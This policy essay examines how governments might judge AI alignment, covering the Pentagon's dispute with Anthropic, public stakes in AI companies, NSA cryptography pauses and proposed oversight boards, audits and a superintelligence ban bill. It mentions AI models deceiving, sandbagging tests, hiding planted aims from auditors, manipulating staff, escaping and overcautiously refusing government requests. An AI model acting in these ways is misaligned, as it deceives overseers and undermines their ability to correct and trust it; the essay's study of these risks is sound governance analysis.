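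Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that companies can't keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban. A supplier that knows its model is unreliable for some military purpose also now has a strong reason not to tell officials, which may be just as harmful.

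### Claude's values as a security risk

Michael's memo gave three technical reasons of widely varying quality for distrusting Claude. One was that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation. The evidence in Lin's court showed that it couldn't, because the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed it. The government abandoned this claim, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes.

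He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. But an engineer could have quickly explained to an official that an installed model is static, and that to change it Anthropic has to train a new version, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

Michael's third reason, that the model could contain hidden biases or back doors, is much stronger. Government lawyers later said Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". A developer could do something like this. In the auditing exercise at Anthropic, the team that could only exchange messages with the model failed to find the aim planted in it. Huamani reports that the lawyers also told Lin that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like physical hardware.

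Officials had therefore identified a real alignment problem but raised it against only one company. If the Pentagon can't tell what Anthropic trained into Claude, it can't tell what OpenAI or Google trained into their models either. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the appeals judges made the general point at the May hearing. One worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and the other called it "a fundamental black box".

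Giving testers better access would help more with this than changing suppliers. Lin noted that the Pentagon didn't explain in the record why its own tests would fail to find hidden biases. Evaluation awareness would have been a good explanation, but the Pentagon didn't offer it there.

The dispute also depends on whose intentions a model should follow. A model that refuses a general's request because Anthropic trained it to refuse is aligned with its developer, but the general would consider it broken. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The appeals court treated the refusals as evidence that Claude might not cooperate in a war. That is a fair concern about reliability, but users can see a refusal, whereas a misaligned model might appear to cooperate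 while pursuing something that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon wanted.

Anthropic and the Pentagon both thought that nobody could fully predict what Claude would do. Anthropic concluded from this that Claude shouldn't control weapons, while the Pentagon decided it should buy its AI elsewhere.

Under a central project, officials would set the model's intended values themselves, so this conflict would disappear. They still wouldn't know whether the model had learned those values, and they would no longer have an independent supplier to tell them it wasn't ready.

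### Shares in AI companies

On June 5, Trump said his team would "look into" having AI companies give the American public an ownership stake. Senior officials had reportedly already held preliminary talks with companies about buying shares (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). In July, Kalash wrote that OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake.

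Senator Bernie Sanders had gone much further days before Trump's remarks, announcing a bill for a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they would pay in stock to a public fund. The public would own half of each company if existing shareholders handed over half their shares, but a third if each company issued new shares equal to half its existing ones.

These proposals are mainly about who gets the money. Sanders argued that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the wealth it creates should benefit everyone. A fund could pay every citizen a dividend even if no one in government knew how a model behaves.

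Ownership could still affect safety by changing how strictly the state regulates. Kalash warns that a government that owns part of an AI company may be less willing to investigate it, hold it liable for harm or enforce competition law against it. If a safety delay reduced the value of a $1 trillion company by 10%, a government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion on paper, and one with a 50% stake would lose $50 billion.

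The government already has a financial interest in AI companies because it taxes their profits at 21%. A 5% stake would raise its claim on each dollar of taxable profit from 21 cents to about 25, and a 50% stake to about 60. A small stake therefore wouldn't change the financial incentive much. The political effect could be larger, since newspapers would report the value of the stake every day, and voters might blame officials when it fell.

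Kalash would put the shares in a public fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund would have few or no votes and no power over models' outputs. This would reduce the conflict of interest but give the state no more control over training than it has now. He adds that companies may welcome a small public stake because it could cost them less than strict regulation. OpenAI's reported offer would make sense for that reason.

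He also suggests that companies could offer other things in return for public support, including safety testing of their models. Depending on the terms, the testing could give officials evidence about alignment, which dividends would not.

Foreign customers may object to any government stake. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted by Buntz, predicted that nobody abroad would trust a company partly owned by the US government, and compared this to American distrust of the Chinese company Huawei.

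### The NSA and research on codes

By the end of 2026, officials were also trying to direct research inside the companies. The *New York Times* reported in early December that the NSA, which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the preceding weeks to pause their work on cryptography, according to HeadTopics' *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research*. The agency wanted any further work to be done by a small team that worked closely with it.

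The companies' own results had alarmed the agency. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The companies and the administration had been discussing this privately since the summer. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company paused.

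Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that did not mention a pause. The companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They also defended the research, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing the research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

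This is a much better example of officials understanding a technical danger than the Pentagon's memo. The NSA has employed specialists in the subject for decades, and they can check whether a reported weakness is real. A pause could also end fairly naturally once banks, governments and internet companies have moved to the new standards. The weaknesses will matter much less then, although spies could still read old messages they had stored. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving in the first half of 2027.

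But the agency has a conflict of interest. It could use the weaknesses to read other countries' messages, so it might want to keep the research secret for reasons other than public safety. It has publicly urged organizations to adopt the new standards sooner than even the companies had expected, which counts somewhat against this suspicion.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, officials have more control in practice than the voluntary process in the June order suggests. But he doesn't name the models or say why they were rejected or pulled back, so outsiders can't tell whether alignment was a factor.

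He calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. But its skills in codes and hacking don't necessarily carry over to alignment. If the NSA wanted to pause the training of a possibly misaligned model, it would have nothing comparable to a broken code to show the company, and no new standard for deciding when to resume.

### China and India

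Other governments have different sources of power over AI companies. China's approval rules let officials stop a public AI service before it launches. Kalash writes that China is also building AI infrastructure as an industrial and geopolitical project.

The Indian government gains influence over domestic AI developers by giving them public money and computing power through its IndiaAI Mission. According to reports that Kalash cites, it could take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading developer, in return for such support. He thinks the size of the stake matters less than the principle that a state can ask for shares when public computing power helps build a company's models.

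These methods bring officials in at different stages. A Chinese official who reviews a service has a finished model to test, while an Indian official who allocates computing power may have to decide before training begins. American officials have mostly put pressure on companies with plenty of private money, usually after a model or a discovery existed. If the United States began supplying its companies with computing power as India does, its officials would also face decisions before training.

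## Proposed designs for putting expert judgment into a state project

Several proposals would give officials better advice about alignment, or hand their decisions to people with more technical knowledge. The most detailed is Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). She asks how to make a central US project less dangerous if it happens, and takes no position on whether the country should have one.

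### Tracking the difficulty of alignment

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to keep estimating how hard alignment is, because scientists disagree and the answer should affect how fast the project goes. Staff would track faults such as deception, reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the intended task) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). If a remedy kept working as models grew, alignment would look easier. If remedies stopped working, leaders should be ready to give up the race and turn to diplomacy.

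Because of evaluation awareness, worsening results on these measurements would be stronger evidence than improving ones. Hastings-Woodhouse partly allows for this, since she thinks a clear inability to develop reliable tests soon enough should itself trigger a pause.

### One test result, from an engineer to the board

Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as quarterly, and whenever a model showed a capability on a specified list. They would also report each time effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had grown by a set factor. At the time of the proposal, OpenAI's safety rules used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. If effective computing power grew a hundredfold, a factor of two would produce six reports and a factor of six would produce two.

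Some warnings can't wait for a scheduled report. Suppose that, halfway through a training run, an engineer notices that the model does worse on hacking tests whenever the instructions mention that a high score will lead to restrictions. The model may be hiding its abilities, or this may be a quirk of the wording. Under the plan, the result would reach a decision as follows:

1. The engineer asks a designated colleague to halt the run. Senior staff take turns at this duty, and whoever has it stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people.
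2. Within the hour, the engineer sends a written justification to an audit team and a risk monitoring team.
3. If the threat seems credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch hear of it within several more hours.
4. Staff who want to resume the run present a safety case to the board.
5. The board votes, and the run stays paused unless a supermajority approves.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying CRITIC for urgent messages. American agencies have used this system since 1959 to warn the president of threats. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

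The engineer's managers might instead call the result a quirk, train the model until the behavior disappeared and carry on. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty fixes like this can teach a model to hide it. The engineer could then use a dissent channel based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three people with relevant expertise, preferably from outside the engineer's chain of command, would hear the case and have to resolve it. The engineer could stay anonymous by sending a representative, and could appeal the decision.

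Letting junior staff halt a run might help a spy or a saboteur, so Hastings-Woodhouse would require approval from increasingly senior people for longer pauses. Ten false alarms that each halted a 100-day run for an hour would delay it by less than half a day. She also considers letting staff only request a pause, but that would be too slow if a model could escape within minutes, and she doesn't think anyone has ruled that out.

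These rules would have helped with Challenger, where the officials who approved the launch never heard of the engineers' objection. The rules would get the hacking result to the board quickly, but the board would still have to work out what it meant.

### Choosing the board, and overruling it

The board would also vote at four routine checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before internal use, and before the model got access to new systems or more computing power. At each one, the technical staff would have to make a safety case for the project to continue. Board members would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centers, information and staff.

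Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board's powers to be binding because advice is easy to ignore. In 1945, four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but they weren't full members and their recommendations weren't binding. She would model the appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can belong to one party, the law requires expertise in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. However, the Energy Department only has to respond to that board's recommendations, so she would model her proposed board's legal powers on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

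The president and Senate would thus have to choose experts themselves, a problem the board was meant to solve for them. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that expertise in AI risk is much less established than expertise in nuclear safety, and warns that a good publication record in machine learning does not prove that someone has it. She suggests recruiting from CAISI, independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and the people who test weapons for the military. The Academy's list would help if the people compiling it could recognize the right experts.

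She would require a supermajority for decisions that may be irreversible, but doesn't say how large. If four of the five votes were needed, the president's party could not approve a model without at least one vote from outside the party. Requiring four votes would also reduce the effect of individual mistakes. Suppose each member independently has a 30% chance of approving an unsafe model and an 80% chance of approving a safe one. If three votes are enough, the board approves 16% of unsafe models and 94% of safe ones. If four are needed, it approves only 3% of unsafe models but blocks about a quarter of safe ones. Neither rule helps much if all five members rely on the same misleading test.

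Under this plan, a president could stop a training run at any time, but only the board could let it resume. A president who wanted to continue might try to replace the members. In June 2025, President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before his term ended. Leaving seats empty would be less useful, because a board with too few members to vote couldn't approve anything unless Congress let the remaining members act alone. The president could also tell the staff to continue without approval, which would break the law, but few people outside a secret project would know.

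The board would also set the acceptable level of risk, which is harder to justify because setting it is a political decision. Congress could set the limit and leave the board to judge whether a model met it. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to keep the board out of strategy, such as negotiations with China, though she concedes that fear of a rival could affect the board's judgment of what is safe.

A more basic objection is that even an expert board may be unable to judge a system far more capable than its members. Hastings-Woodhouse largely agrees. She doubts that anyone can write a watertight safety case for very advanced models before it becomes possible to train them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. Under her rule, a board that can't tell whether a model is safe must vote no. Its members therefore have an easier task than it seems, since they mainly have to recognize that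 the evidence is inadequate.

Board members would also have to keep voting no while intelligence agencies reported progress in China. To make a long pause bearable, she proposes that a national laboratory develop ways to check whether other countries were keeping to an agreement to slow down. If that work failed, the board would face enormous pressure to vote yes.

### Auditors and risk estimators

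Hastings-Woodhouse assigns two more jobs to separate teams. One, an audit team, would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. It would resemble a group at Anthropic that tries to show how the company's alignment methods could fail. She suggests that a special inspector general could lead the team, like the one who monitored American spending on rebuilding Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand documents and hear from whistleblowers, and they report to Congress, so a president would find it harder to bypass the board unnoticed. But few people have expertise in both auditing and AI.

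The risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but have no say in how to respond. In 1983, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended a clear distinction between assessing risks and managing them. It did not want entirely separate staff, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse still favors a separate team, with frequent meetings, because she thinks there would be strong pressure to distort the estimates.

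In the hacking-test example, the auditors would ask whether the model could have hidden its abilities in other tests too, and the risk team would estimate the danger of resuming. That estimate might look more exact than it was. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that there is no established method for such forecasts and that experts' estimates differ enormously. She suggests that the project's own AI models might help, with the board's approval. This seems unwise if the danger is that those models are deceptive.

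### Worldwide shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving one or more companies in charge of building AGI. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. China, for example, might own up to 20%. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies, but could still block a product or shut down development until they met its safety standards. Bostrom regards the present system as a rough version of this. He thinks foreign shareholders would have less reason to race against the project or sabotage it.

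Wide ownership wouldn't necessarily mean wide control, because a company could separate profits from votes. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If the founders held 1% of the shares, all of them special, and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread.

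Shareholders are also unlikely to judge alignment well, and Bostrom doesn't rely on them to do so. He expects AI to advance too quickly for ordinary regulation and compares the situation to a military campaign, which nobody could run by issuing regulations. He suggests placing officials inside the company, creating an oversight board, or arranging regular meetings with a task force of technical experts and senior officials. The results would depend heavily on the competence and values of the people in key positions. He doesn't explain the hardest part, which is how a government would find those people.

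A government that had promised to protect investors might also hesitate to order a pause that would cost them billions. Bostrom could answer that the government could still shut down development, and that investors care about more than dividends because they have to live in the world the company creates. His comparison with nationalization is mainly about fairness. An American government project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere, while anyone with some savings could buy shares in the company. This is a reasonable argument about who should benefit, but broad ownership wouldn't prevent the company from misreading its tests.

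### A partnership of allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. He ranks it against private and purely national projects on seven desirable qualities, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
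| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: outsiders can't steal the AI | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: no deployment before rigorous tests show the AI is safe and aligned | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: no harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: little risk of provoking conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse, for example to undermine democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

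The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria, but the rankings are Belfield's own judgments, and he says specialists have no consensus. The rankings also don't show how large the differences between projects are. Feasibility differs from the other criteria because a project can't meet any of them if governments can't agree to create it.

He expects better decisions because the United States would have to share and discuss evidence with its partners, instead of letting one leader decide in secret. An alliance would also bring in Britain, which has the best-funded government evaluator. But Belfield expects the US government to consult its allies and then decide for itself. If British testers thought a model was misaligned and the president disagreed, Britain could only object or leave.

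Leaving would be a serious threat, since companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are essential to the supply chain for AI chips. But several of these countries depend on the United States for defense, as Belfield acknowledges, so they might not dare to leave. He proposes beginning with a pilot project and expanding it gradually. This makes the partnership easier to start, but the partnership may not be ready before companies build AGI.

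### A pause until a new department is ready

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Developers could not train or modify such systems, or release new ones, until a Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The threshold is half the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, by Belfield's figures.

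A limit on computing power is easy to apply because officials can know before training starts how much will be used. But more efficient training could produce a dangerous model below the limit. The new secretary would adjust the limit every year. Taken literally, the ban on modifying covered systems would stop a developer from retraining a model to correct an alignment fault.

After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order systems taken offline, modified or disabled. These powers cover more stages than those of any existing American agency. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, describes an expert board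 that would give independent scientific advice. The board could not stop anything, unlike the one in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, so a president who disliked the law could choose a secretary who approved every model.

The secretary would have wide discretion in interpreting the bill. The sponsors' summary counts a system as superintelligent if it matches people across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to deceive humans. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, so a strict secretary could argue that the ban already covered it, while a lenient one might wait for a system that deceived its own developers about something important.

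Some people in the technology industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, because other countries could keep developing AI. The bill would have the government seek such an agreement, but the pause could begin without one. Casar answers in Roll Call that no other industry sets its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address what China would do. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, adds that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific advances. Casar says existing and smaller systems could still produce medical breakthroughs, though presumably fewer.

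Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, and President Trump could still veto it.

### Mandatory audits

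The state could instead leave companies in charge and require independent experts to inspect them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, wants this for all frontier developers. Leading proposals in Congress include continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, but in December AP found no clear consensus on what could become law.

These proposals differ in what happens after a bad result. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would require developers to give information to an Energy Department program before deploying a system. The program would use this information to help prepare recommendations to Congress, which could take years to act on them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed framework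 could not block a release, while Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse one, as it can with aircraft.

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act defines "independent verification organizations", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but he thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override many state AI laws.

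The voluntary accord of September 2026 allows a company to choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to find too many problems. A law could have a regulator assign the auditors and charge the developers for them. It could also guarantee auditors access to model weights and training data, which matters more as models get better at recognizing tests. These measures wouldn't ensure that auditors do the work. The Nimrod's independent adviser, for example, approved the aircraft's safety case without reading the reports. A regulator could test the auditors by giving them models with planted flaws and dismissing those who missed too many.

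Audits also tend to come late. Belfield suggests that independent assessors could review a developer's safety case before a large training run, and that developers might eventually need a regulator's approval to start the run. If Hastings-Woodhouse's plan included this requirement, companies would still decide what to build, but a regulator could stop them at the plan's first checkpoint.

| Design | Who judges alignment | What they can see | What they can stop |
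|---|---|---|---|
| Central project with a binding board | Technical experts whom the president nominates | Models, staff and safety cases | Training, internal use and new permissions |
| Worldwide shareholders | Managers, regulators and perhaps an oversight board | Whatever the government requires | Development and release, if the government acts |
| Allied partnership | The US government, after consulting its partners | Evidence shared within the project | Everything, but allies can only object or leave |
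| New AI department | A cabinet secretary with expert advisers | Plans and models at every stage | Development, release and systems already in use |
| Mandatory audits | Independent auditors | Whatever the law guarantees | Nothing, unless a regulator can act on their findings |

Much of Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would work without a central project. Congress could require every frontier developer to have a dissent panel, to let its engineers halt a run, and to get a public board's approval at each checkpoint. One advantage she sees in a central project is that a single set of rules for pausing would apply and no domestic competitor could gain by ignoring them. A law that bound all American developers equally would have much the same effect, though the board would have to watch several companies instead of one.
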